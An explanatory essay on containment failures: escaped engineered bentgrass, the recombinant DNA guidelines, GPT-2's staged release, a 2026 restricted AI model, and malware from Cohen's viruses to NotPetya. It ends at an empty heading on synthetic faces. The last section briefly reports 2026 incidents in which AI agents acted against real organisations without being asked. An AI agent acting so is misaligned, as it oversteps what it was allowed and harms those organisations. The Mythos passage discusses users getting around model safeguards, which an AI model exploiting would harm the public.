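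The fields flowered in June 2003. *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass* (Watrud, Lee and colleagues, 2004) reports how far the pollen spread. The researchers raised seedlings from resident plants already growing in the area and from sentinel plants, ordinary bentgrass they had set out to catch pollen. They sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate and tested the survivors for the engineered gene. Of the 138 sentinel plants, 75 had resistant offspring, as did 29 of the 69 resident plants. The farthest sentinel with resistant offspring was 21 km away, and the farthest resident was 14 km away. Most of the gene flow was within 2 km, in the direction of the prevailing wind.

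These figures are for plants with at least one resistant seedling. The share of seedlings that were resistant was far lower, at 0.03% for resident bentgrass and 0.04% for its wild relative redtop. Long-distance pollination was therefore widespread, but it produced only a small share of the seeds. Earlier laboratory work had found that only 1% of bentgrass pollen was still viable two hours after release. However, a wind of 10 km an hour carries pollen 20 km in that time, and 162 hectares of bentgrass release enough pollen that 1% is still a large amount.

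Seed turned out to be a bigger problem than pollen. In August 2003, two windstorms hit the fields while the cut grass lay drying in rows, and scattered its ripe seed inside and outside the control area. APHIS's *The Scotts Company and Monsanto Company Petition* (2016), an impact statement from the federal agency that regulates engineered plants, attributes the spread to "an unforeseen wind event". Zapiola and Mallory-Smith describe strong winds as characteristic of the area. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, told the magazine High Country News in 2018 that she had warned the agency beforehand that allowing the seed fields amounted to releasing the grass. She has the better case on this point, because strong winds were foreseeable there even though the exact dates of the storms were not.

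The legal barrier was weak as well. A 2005 government audit found that APHIS did not track where field trials were or review companies' plans for containing them.

### Thirteen years of removal

Scotts took the fields out of production after the 2003 harvest and began removing escaped plants. From 2003 to 2006 Mallory-Smith's group surveyed canals, ditches, ponds and roadsides in and around the control area. In 2003 they found no resistant plants outside the fields. By 2006, 62% of the creeping bentgrass plants they tested were resistant.

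The group's seedling tests help to explain the rise. In 2003, 2.7% of seedlings from ordinary creeping bentgrass carried the gene. In 2006 none of 3,494 did, but the researchers sampled different places each year, so they could not compare the years directly. Pollination at such rates could not have produced a population that was 62% resistant, but seed from escaped plants could have, since between 90% and 99% of their seedlings were resistant. People also helped the resistant plants by spraying glyphosate along the waterways, which killed competing plants. In 2006 there was still only about one resistant plant per kilometre of bank. Mallory-Smith and her colleague returned at least once every year from 2008 to 2016 and found resistant plants each time.

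A second escape went unnoticed for longer. Scotts had also run trials in Canyon County, Idaho, where two fields totalling 34 hectares produced seed, and the company destroyed the plants there in 2006. In 2010 landowners across the Snake River in Malheur County, Oregon, noticed that Roundup no longer killed the bentgrass in their ditches, and Mallory-Smith identified it as the engineered variety. No trials had taken place in that county. The Idaho fields are the suspected source, but nobody has confirmed how the grass escaped.

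APHIS calls eradication "elusive", though its statement also records progress. In the spring of 2015 Scotts surveyed about 72,500 hectares across the three counties and found 624 resistant plants, 478 of them in Malheur County. The company also seems to have cleared an island in the Snake River where the grass had turned up in 2012. These are the company's own counts, and local officials complained that it would not tell them where it had treated the grass. Most of the plants could be removed with money and persistence, but removing the last few may not be feasible, because one missed plant can reseed a ditch.

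### What harm the grass did

The ecological damage so far appears small. Without glyphosate, the resistance gene neither helps nor harms the bentgrass, so it does not take over or die out. APHIS rated resistant and ordinary bentgrass as equal weed risks. Surveys along the Deschutes and Snake Rivers found no resistant plants. High Country News reported in 2018 that the grass had not caused the catastrophe some opponents of genetic engineering had predicted, and that no foreign buyer had rejected local crops because of it.

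In 2013, an Oregon farmer found genetically engineered wheat in his field, a variety that Monsanto had tested in the state and then abandoned. Japan and South Korea temporarily stopped buying wheat from the region. The mere presence of an unapproved plant can cost exporting farmers money, whatever its effect on the local ecology.

The bentgrass did cause more mundane problems. It grows in irrigation ditches, where it traps sediment and slows the water. For years Roundup was the only weedkiller that farmers could legally use near water there, and it was useless against this plant. Regulators did not approve an alternative for summer use until 2017. Control reportedly cost about $250,000 a year. The resistance gene also moved into other species. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith confirmed 82 resistant hybrid seedlings from redtop, and had earlier found a single hybrid with rabbitfoot grass, a more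 distant relative. Hybrids can make control harder because crews looking for bentgrass may not recognise them.

Some of the evidence for low harm is weaker than it appears. The Oregon State surveys counted resistant plants and tracked the gene, but did not measure effects on neighbouring species. Years of removal also kept the plants' numbers down, so nobody knows how an unmanaged population would have behaved. The US Forest Service had objected to the companies' first request to lift regulation because its staff already used glyphosate against ordinary bentgrass, and it would stop working wherever the resistant kind spread.

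APHIS fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007, the most it could impose. In January 2017 it stopped regulating the grass, concluding in the Federal Register (2017) that the plant was "not likely to be a plant pest". That legal test is narrow, covering organisms that injure plants but not those that are merely weedy or expensive to control. Scotts promised not to sell the grass and to keep giving technical advice, but its obligation to pay for control was to end in 2018. Farmers and local governments then had no legal way to make the company pay for whatever remained.

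The outcome was mild largely because of the trait the companies had chosen. Resistance to a weedkiller helps a plant only where someone sprays it. Mallory-Smith worries more about a weedy species engineered to tolerate drought, salt or heat, which would have an advantage in the wild.

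## Restrictions lifted by decision: recombinant DNA and withheld AI models

The US government lifted its restrictions on the engineered bentgrass only after the plant had escaped. Most technologies, however, leave a controlled environment because the people responsible for the barriers choose to remove them. They may have concluded that the risk is smaller or the benefit larger than they had thought, or that rivals can already do the same thing. Whether the release turns out well then depends on their judgement and evidence, however good the barriers were.

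The best-documented example is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources, usually to put it into a bacterium that copies it every time it divides. Biologists voluntarily stopped some of this work in 1974, resumed it under strict rules and had relaxed most of those rules by 1982. AI companies have since gone through a similar sequence with individual models within months.

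### The pause of 1974

Concern about recombinant DNA began with a single experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH while it wrote and revised the rules.

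Two years later the technique had become much easier. At a conference in June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to join two plasmids, small loops of bacterial DNA, and put the result into *E. coli*. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

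In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. No harm had occurred, but nobody could estimate the danger. The committee could not enforce its request, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that scientists universally observed the pause.

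### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. The experiments that could have measured the risk were among those they had stopped, so they decided to rank experiments by conjectured hazard and require more containment for the higher ranks. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, championed biological containment, which let scientists resume some work without relying entirely on physical barriers.

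The participants knew more about DNA than about disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience of handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on such evidence, and experts did not settle the question until 1977.

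On the last evening a panel of lawyers explained legal liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the research. This made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves. The next day only four or five voted against the organisers' statement. They included Cohen and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, both of whom had signed the call for a pause. Fear of outside regulation gave the participants a reason other than safety to reach agreement by lunchtime, though that doesn't make the agreed rules wrong.

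### Rules that nobody could revise

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned the others a minimum level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 carrying approved plasmids or viruses. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, scientists reached the higher levels by weakening K-12 further, for instance by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory, or by making it sensitive to sunlight and to bile acids in the gut. They then had to send NIH data on how well the weakened strain survived.

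At first the guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 work for several months while a board of residents studied the question. The members, who included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, had known nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions.

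Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. He regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not brought in experts on infection. NIH had also failed to include any procedure for changing them, so they stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years while officials held hearings and answered lawsuits. One plaintiff sued to block an experiment designed to measure the risk, but the court refused to block it in March 1978.

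NIH relaxed the rules quickly once it had a procedure for revising them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the main steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH lowers containment levels generally, exempts the experiments it considers least hazardous and creates a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers physical containment for some work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, and lets many scientists notify only a local committee |
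| November 1980 | NIH lowers physical containment again and cuts more of the notification requirements |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | NIH simplifies the rules but keeps them mandatory for institutions that it funds |

### The evidence for relaxing them

The most important evidence concerned the host bacterium, K-12. Experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. They based this judgement on how bacteria cause epidemics. A bacterium has to settle in the body, resist its defences, do damage and spread to other people, and a strain that has lost those abilities will not regain them all from one added gene.

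Molecular biologists also found in the late 1970s that animal genes contain stretches called introns, which the cell has to cut out of its working copy of the gene before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a natural animal gene that ended up in a bacterium by chance was unlikely to produce a working protein, harmful or otherwise.

Then there was the safety record. By 1983, Talbot could write that laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years with no demonstrated hazard. Statisticians have a rough rule for such records. If n independent trials produce no harm, the true rate of harm per trial, p, is unlikely to be higher than the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

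(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Three million harmless clones would put the rate of harm below about one in a million. But this estimate assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm, and a cancer that took twenty years to develop would not yet have appeared. It also assumes that the clones resemble the ones people worry about. Scientists had made most of the clones in a weak host, E. coli K-12, and the guidelines had barred the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The record was therefore good evidence that ordinary work with K-12 was safe, but much poorer evidence about other experiments.

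The timing is also somewhat suspect, because NIH finalised its formal programme for assessing the risks in September 1979, nine months after the first big relaxation. The 1978 revision therefore rested mainly on expert opinion and existing research. That opinion was well founded about K-12, but the opponents who wanted more testing first had a reasonable case.

Several people who had urged caution changed their minds. Roy Curtiss, the geneticist who had proposed separate tests for escape, survival and harm, had wanted tighter restrictions than Berg's committee did. He later came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and asked NIH to ease their containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's description of one of his letters. In 1981, David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. NIH's advisory committee,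 which by then included lawyers and other non-scientists, voted 17 to 3 to keep the simplified rules compulsory.

On the favourable reading, the system worked as intended: scientists started with strict rules because they knew little, then loosened them as they learned more. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, takes this view in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thinks the process delayed the research by two or three years at most. That was a modest delay in return for protection against a hazard that nobody could then estimate.

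### Insulin and commercial pressure

Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, during the pause. The technique's inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had signed the call for the pause four months earlier. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussion, but most participants at Asilomar did not know about it. Cohen later defended the patent partly as a safety measure, because Stanford could require the companies it licensed to follow the NIH rules.

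By 1977 several groups were racing to put the insulin gene into bacteria. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers cloned the rat gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the clones for a time after discovering the breach, before destroying them. A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory reported that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Facing restrictions in Cambridge, Walter Gilbert's group took some of its work to a P4 laboratory in Britain.

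Boyer had meanwhile co-founded Genentech and found a legal way around the rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene would have required a P4 laboratory, because a piece of human DNA might also carry unknown viral genes. Genentech's collaborators instead built an insulin gene from chemicals, and in September 1978 they used it to produce insulin in bacteria. The loophole was arguably benign, because a synthetic gene contains only what its makers put into it, and the method therefore removed the hazard that the rule was meant to control.

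Factories needed a further permission because the 1978 guidelines required special approval for certain experiments in volumes above 10 litres, and making a drug takes far more than that. Companies with no legal duty to seek approval submitted their plans anyway, and NIH approved large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Eli Lilly began selling the insulin after American regulators approved it in October 1982, about four years after human insulin was first produced in bacteria.

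Yi argues that commercial ambitions contributed to the relaxation of the restrictions, and they surely added to the impatience. But the Falmouth experts had reached their conclusion about K-12 more than a year before Genentech made insulin, and nothing learned since has overturned it. Commercial ambitions better explain the pace of the later changes, and perhaps the lack of interest in questions that studies of K-12 could not answer.

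### Questions left outside the room

Baltimore had opened Asilomar by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the technique. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology, but did not invite him. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

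The narrow agenda had a practical reason, since the participants had three and a half days and barely agreed on laboratory safety. But the first excluded subject came up again within five years. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH penalised him by restricting his grants. It later had its committee review proposals to transfer genes into patients, and the first authorised experiment took place in 1990.

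In June 1982 the committee again considered military uses and decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because its members considered the 1972 treaty against such weapons sufficient. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly running a large biological weapons programme. An NIH guideline would hardly have stopped that programme, so the committee's decision probably made no practical difference, but the episode shows how little a set of laboratory rules could cover.

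The original NIH guidelines prohibited the deliberate release of organisms containing recombinant DNA into the environment, according to the agency's draft environmental assessment. In 1983, NIH nevertheless approved a plan by Californian scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. A federal judge stopped the trial in 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects, and the first sprayings did not take place until 1987.

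Years of safe work with K-12 had little bearing on that decision. K-12 was safe largely because it survived poorly outside the laboratory, whereas bacteria sprayed on a crop must survive outdoors for at least a while to be useful. The people who relaxed the laboratory rules were right about what they had studied, but the public and some officials could easily take their success as evidence that genetic engineering in general was safe.

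### GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but declined to publish the full version. It feared people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI published a much smaller version at once and said it would use the delay to study the effects. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

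Withholding the model protected only its trained parameters. OpenAI had published a paper describing the model's design and how it gathered the training text. In August two recent Brown University graduates released a model of the same size, trained by following that description. The object claim held, but the reproduction claim failed after about six months. This transfer by learning was quick because the graduates needed only rented computers and some skill.

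When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, about nine months after announcing it, the company said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version released in August, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had therefore shown that the full release would add little to what was already public, but it had not shown that GPT-2 was harmless.

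Critics accused OpenAI at the time of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The lack of detected misuse is only weak evidence for their view, because nobody can reliably identify all machine-written text, and the staged release may itself have discouraged some abuse. The delay placed little burden on anyone, but it probably also achieved little, because the smaller versions and the copy from Brown gave a determined spammer most of what the full model offered.

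NIH could have tightened its DNA guidelines again if a hazard had appeared, and for a while it revised them about every three months. But OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it, and this difference matters for later decisions.

### Mythos and the limits of one company's restraint

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had performed strongly on cyber ranges. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards. The DNA rules were lifted because experts concluded that a feared hazard was absent. Releasing a model with safeguards doesn't require that conclusion, because the model may still have the underlying capability. The safety of the release depends on the containment assumption that users who try to get around the safeguards will mostly fail.

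That assumption is easier to test than the harmlessness of a new organism, because the company can pay people to attack the safeguards before and after release. Anthropic can also correct some mistakes by adding safeguards or withdrawing access, because it runs its models on computers it controls or rents and does not publish their parameters. It cannot undo what users have already done with the model.

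The company also has no control over what others publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the most capable models by about four months. Suppose that unrestricted access to a model would cause harm at a rate of h per month, that the developer withholds it for T months, and that an equally capable open-weight model appears after L months. If the open model does as much harm as the original would have done, then

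harm prevented ≤ h × min(T, L).

If the lag L before an open equivalent appears is four months, a developer that holds its model back for a year prevents no more harm than one that waits four months. Anthropic's restriction lasted about two months, so on that estimate it ended before an open equivalent was due. But the lag also limits what safeguards can do, because a person they stop may only need to wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can alter.

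Epoch's figure measures general capability, and an open model that matches a restricted one overall can still be months behind or ahead at finding software flaws. Outsiders also cannot measure how far open models lag behind those that companies keep entirely private. A very large model may be expensive to run even when its parameters are free, which would delay some attackers further. The estimate is also for a single moment, and the lag could grow if the publishers of open models began withholding their best work, or shrink if someone stole a leading company's parameters.

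A four-month delay is worth more if defenders get the model first and use the time to repair the flaws it finds. The formula treats h as fixed, but these repairs reduce the harm an equivalent model will do when it reaches everyone else. The size of that reduction depends on how many of the flaws the owners of vulnerable systems fix before the open model is released.

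## Computer code that was released, leaked or spread by itself

Any published program is as hard to recall as GPT-2 was, because copies cost almost nothing and the author cannot find and delete them all once other people have them. A program written to show that an attack is possible can often carry out that attack without changes. By contrast, a physicist with a working bomb design still has to build each bomb, and the engineered bentgrass needed soil, water and a growing season to multiply.

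Software runs only on compatible machines, which helps defenders because the people who maintain those machines can change them. The NYU ransomware, for example, worked only in its laboratory set-up. When a program gets out and does work elsewhere, the remedy is to repair the vulnerable machines rather than recall the copies, and thousands of separate owners have to make those repairs.

### Cohen's viruses

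In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, planned an experiment for a weekly seminar on computer security. He wanted to show that a program could spread by copying itself into other programs, and to learn how serious a threat this was. His teacher Len Adleman suggested the name "virus". *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes five trials on a shared Unix computer. Cohen avoided using programming errors, which an administrator can correct, because he wanted to know whether the security rules themselves would stop a virus.

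The administrators agreed to the trials. As precautions, Cohen triggered every infection by hand, recorded where the virus went, kept its code in encrypted pieces and cleaned the infected files afterwards. The virus did no damage. In every trial it gained full control of the computer within an hour, and once it took less than five minutes. Cohen had expected the attack to work, but not so quickly. The virus infected even the files of people who knew about the attack.

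The administrators then banned further security experiments, including a plan to add records that could have helped them track viruses. Cohen spent months asking to test other systems. One security officer would not read his proposals, and administrators would not even give him logs with the private details removed. Cohen replied that a ban stops only the people who obey it. The administrators had some reason to refuse live trials, because other people relied on the computer and some evidently did not know about the experiment, but their refusal to let him study old logs is harder to defend.

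In July 1984 another site gave Cohen two weeks on a Univac computer with stricter rules, designed to keep secret information from people without clearance. He was the only user and had one terminal. After 26 hours of computer time, the virus had moved from a lower security level to a higher one. This broke no rule, because the rules stopped secrets from moving down but let programs move up.

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) explains why better rules of the same kind would not be enough. A virus can spread if users share information, recipients can pass it on, and computers can run it as a program. Under these conditions, a virus that starts with one user can reach everyone connected to that user, even indirectly. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy, but that it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

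Partial protection is possible, however. When Cohen measured sharing on two Unix systems in August 1984, he found that a few users accounted for most of it. Administrators were among the riskiest because they tried out new programs as soon as somebody announced them. He suggested that they use separate accounts for everyday work, which would slow a virus greatly without inconveniencing users. This would give people more time to notice an infection, though it wouldn't prevent one.

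Cohen told the Los Angeles Times that he had made sure his virus did not spread beyond the system he was using, and it seems to have stayed contained. But other viruses were already spreading. *The Program with a Personality*, a 2020 history of an early virus, describes how Rich Skrenta, a high-school student, released Elk Cloner in 1982, the first virus known to circulate on personal computers. Priceonomics' *The first truly viral computer viruses were spread through floppy disks* reports that it reached Skrenta's cousins in another city and a sailor in the US Navy. The two Pakistani brothers who wrote Brain, a widespread virus of 1986, said they had never heard of Skrenta or his program. Several people evidently had the same idea once computers and disks were common, so these viruses and Cohen's most likely arose from the same conditions, and Cohen's contribution was to measure and explain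 the danger.

### The Morris worm

By 1988 the Internet joined more than 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and military sites, and its users had little wish for isolation. On 2 November Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its origin. A worm travels between computers by itself, whereas a virus attaches itself to other programs.

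According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), Morris aimed to demonstrate how inadequate network security was. But *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that a Cornell commission could not establish a clear purpose and thought there might not have been one. Kelty, in *The Morris Worm*, mentions speculation that Morris released the worm early or by accident. He had no controlled environment, and the only containment was the design of the program, which he intended to use little computing time and make few copies on any one machine.

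Morris underestimated how often copies would reach machines that already had the worm. The copies piled up until many computers slowed to a halt or crashed. A trial on a few isolated machines might not have revealed the problem, because each machine would have received copies from only a few others. But there had been a warning in Cohen's mention of an experimental worm at Xerox that accidentally put computers out of service.

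When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, which also cut them off from news of repairs.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Somebody apparently applied that share to the whole Internet:

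0.10 × 60,000 = 6,000.

But the worm could infect only certain types of computer, and other sites did not have them in the same proportion as MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number at 1,000 to 3,000. His estimate drew on more than one site, although the people who replied may not have been typical.

The same researcher estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. His lower figure is too low, because two government laboratories alone reported combined losses of $172,500, mostly in staff time. *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible* (Geymont, 1989) reports that the Cornell commission called an estimate of $96 million grossly exaggerated and self-serving. The worm destroyed no files, and most sites had removed it within two days. Experts told GAO that a few changes to the program could have made it erase files or go undetected for weeks.

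A jury convicted Morris, and the court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Cornell commission accused him of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. It rejected the argument that he had helped by drawing attention to weak security, because the flaws in Unix were already well known. The attention did have useful results, including the creation of a national team to coordinate responses to such emergencies. But Cohen had shown five years earlier that a researcher could demonstrate the danger with permission and without losing control. Kelty notes that academic researchers have since mostly published papers about flaws instead of releasing programs that exploit them.

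Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers. In October 1988 programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, sent out a correction for a flaw that the worm did not use. In November and December intruders used that flaw to enter computers at several sites, including the research company Mitre and Livermore, the laboratory that had run the Nth Country Experiment. Mitre's staff had corrected many machines but missed the one the intruders found. Livermore was still waiting for a correction from the manufacturer of some of its machines. One manufacturer told GAO that fixing a single flaw could require about 12 versions of the correction, and that sending them to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

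### Stuxnet outside its target

Morris designed his worm to spread widely, but the makers of Stuxnet, another worm, wanted to sabotage one installation. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a report for the security company Symantec, concluded that the worm targeted a specific industrial control system, probably in Iran. Most analysts believe the target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control network had no direct connection to the internet. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged making it.

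International inspectors found in late 2009 that Natanz had stopped using 1,000 centrifuges. The Iran Times thought Stuxnet had probably disabled a large part of the plant, though the timing alone can't prove that. If it did, isolating the network did not protect the plant, because people still had to bring in files and equipment from outside.

Symantec could follow the worm's movements because each copy kept a record of the machines it had infected. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that Symantec traced 12,000 infections to attacks on five organisations in Iran between June 2009 and May 2010. All of them began with 10 machines, probably at sites on the edge of the real target, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*. The worm had to spread through surrounding organisations to reach a plant with no outside connection, and its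 ability to spread also carried it abroad.

Security researchers detected Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, about a year after the first of those attacks. Symantec counted more than 100,000 infected computers by the end of September, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Rediff's *Beware of the Stuxnet worm!* (2010) put the number of affected countries at 155. DW's *Cyber sabotage* (2010) listed the United States, Britain and Australia among them.

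The security company Kaspersky counted 86,000 affected systems in India and 34,000 in Indonesia, both more than in Iran, according to The Register (2010). Together, those two counts exceed Symantec's worldwide total at about the same date. Each company may have detected infections more fully where it had more customers. The disagreement matters because a Symantec director told Reuters that the concentration of infections in Iran showed that somebody was targeting installations there (Maclean, 2010, *Cyber attack appears to target Iran, says Symantech*). The infection records and the choice of equipment are better evidence of the target than the national totals.

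Stuxnet apparently did little physical damage outside Iran, despite spreading so far. Even at Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant, where it reached workers' personal computers, a manager said it had caused no significant damage. Its makers failed to limit its spread but were much more successful at limiting the damage. The spread also gave security companies around the world copies to study, and attackers could study them too.

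### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The tool was more than a proof of concept, because the NSA intended to use it, but the agency relied on secrecy to keep it from everyone else. That secrecy put all Windows users at risk, because the tool remained useful only as long as their machines had the flaw.

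In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool that exploited it. In May, about a month after publication, other attackers used the tool in WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya followed in June, just over two months after publication. The comparable lag for the Soviet atomic bomb was four years. The people behind WannaCry did not need an industrial plant, and they did not have to discover the flaw or write their own code to exploit it.

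NotPetya looked like ransomware, but it made data unusable. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) reports that it spread to about 200,000 computers and cost the Danish shipping company Maersk roughly $300 million. CNN (2018) reported that it also hit the drugmaker Merck, the food company Mondelez and the delivery company FedEx. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and put the damage at billions of dollars, without publishing a calculation alongside the statement. Russia denied responsibility.

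The attack was aimed at Ukraine. The security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage occurred there, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If that is a share of the money lost, Maersk's $300 million falls within the remaining 20%, and the total must have been at least $1.5 billion. The figure may instead be the share of infected machines that were in Ukraine, which would make it a poor guide to cost. Either way, NotPetya did serious harm far from its apparent target. Unlike Stuxnet, it did not limit its damage to one kind of installation.

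The link between the leak and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks is unusually firm because both reused the leaked code. How much harm the leak caused is less clear, because criminals were already using ransomware and NotPetya had other ways of spreading. The leak's clearest effect was to give attackers a powerful tool while many machines were still unpatched, even though Microsoft had published a patch a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry.

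### The Aurora generator test

In 2007, researchers also used code to show that a computer attack could damage machinery, but it is much harder to say whether that demonstration led to anything. The Idaho National Laboratory ran the test, which became known as Aurora, for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It staged an attack through a replica of a power plant's control system, and the video shows a generator shaking, smoking and stopping. The laboratory completed the test on 4 March, according to a DHS weekly report quoted by Peterson (2014), a specialist in the security of industrial systems.

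SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Concerned over Threats to Electrical Grid* reported that the laboratory made the video for senior policymakers. DHS wanted industry to act, and a memo listed in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2013-0102* (2013) called the chief nuclear officers of American power companies to a special meeting that June. The video leaked in September. CNN obtained it and agreed to a DHS request to withhold some details.

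Seven years later, in July 2014, DHS released far more by mistake. Someone had requested documents about Operation Aurora, an unrelated series of cyberattacks, and the department instead sent more than 800 pages about the Idaho test, according to SecurityWeek. Many were repetitive weekly reports, but some contained information about facilities that might be vulnerable.

In December 2015 hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and a year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv. The first attack came eight years and nine months after the Idaho test, and about 17 months after the mistaken release. The attackers could have taken the general idea from Aurora, but there appears to be no published evidence that they did, such as borrowed code, stolen papers or testimony. The Idaho researchers had set out to damage a machine, whereas the 2015 attackers switched off the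 supply, which engineers restored within hours.

The Idaho test may have taught attackers little about the physics involved. Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political* describes the physical effect behind the test as something every first-year student of electrical engineering learns, and uses this to criticise power companies for resisting protective equipment. But textbook physics does not prove that someone can cause the effect through a computer network. The Idaho video showed this in 2007, much as the first nuclear test had shown that an atomic bomb could work.

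By 2015 attackers had stronger evidence than the Idaho test that code could destroy machinery, because Stuxnet had probably done so at a real plant. Stuxnet resembles the Idaho test more closely than the Ukrainian blackouts do, and its first recorded attack came only 27 months after the test. But nobody has documented a link between Stuxnet and the test either, and a project that complex may well have been under way before the test in March 2007.

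## AI capabilities that moved from research to fraud and cyberattack

Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant and probably the resources of a state. Criminals who use AI to fake a voice or search a network for weaknesses need far less, because a company or university has already trained the model and made it available. A person starts these attacks, whereas in the 2026 incidents AI agents acted against real organisations without being asked to.

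A paper or a benchmark score (a model's result on a standard test) shows that a capability exists. Before that capability harms anyone, somebody has to build a tool or service that people without research training can use, an attacker needs a reason to prefer it to older methods, and the victim must still rely on defences that it defeats.

Motive is easy to overlook, because attackers already have methods that work. Switching pays only if

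p₁G − c₁ > p₀G − c₀,

where G is what a successful attack brings in, p₁ and c₁ are the new method's chance of success and its cost, and p₀ and c₀ are the same figures for the old method. An ordinary fraudulent email costs almost nothing, so a cleverer but more expensive trick gives most criminals little reason to change. If the trick becomes cheap, they may adopt it quickly without any new research.

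### Synthetic faces and voices

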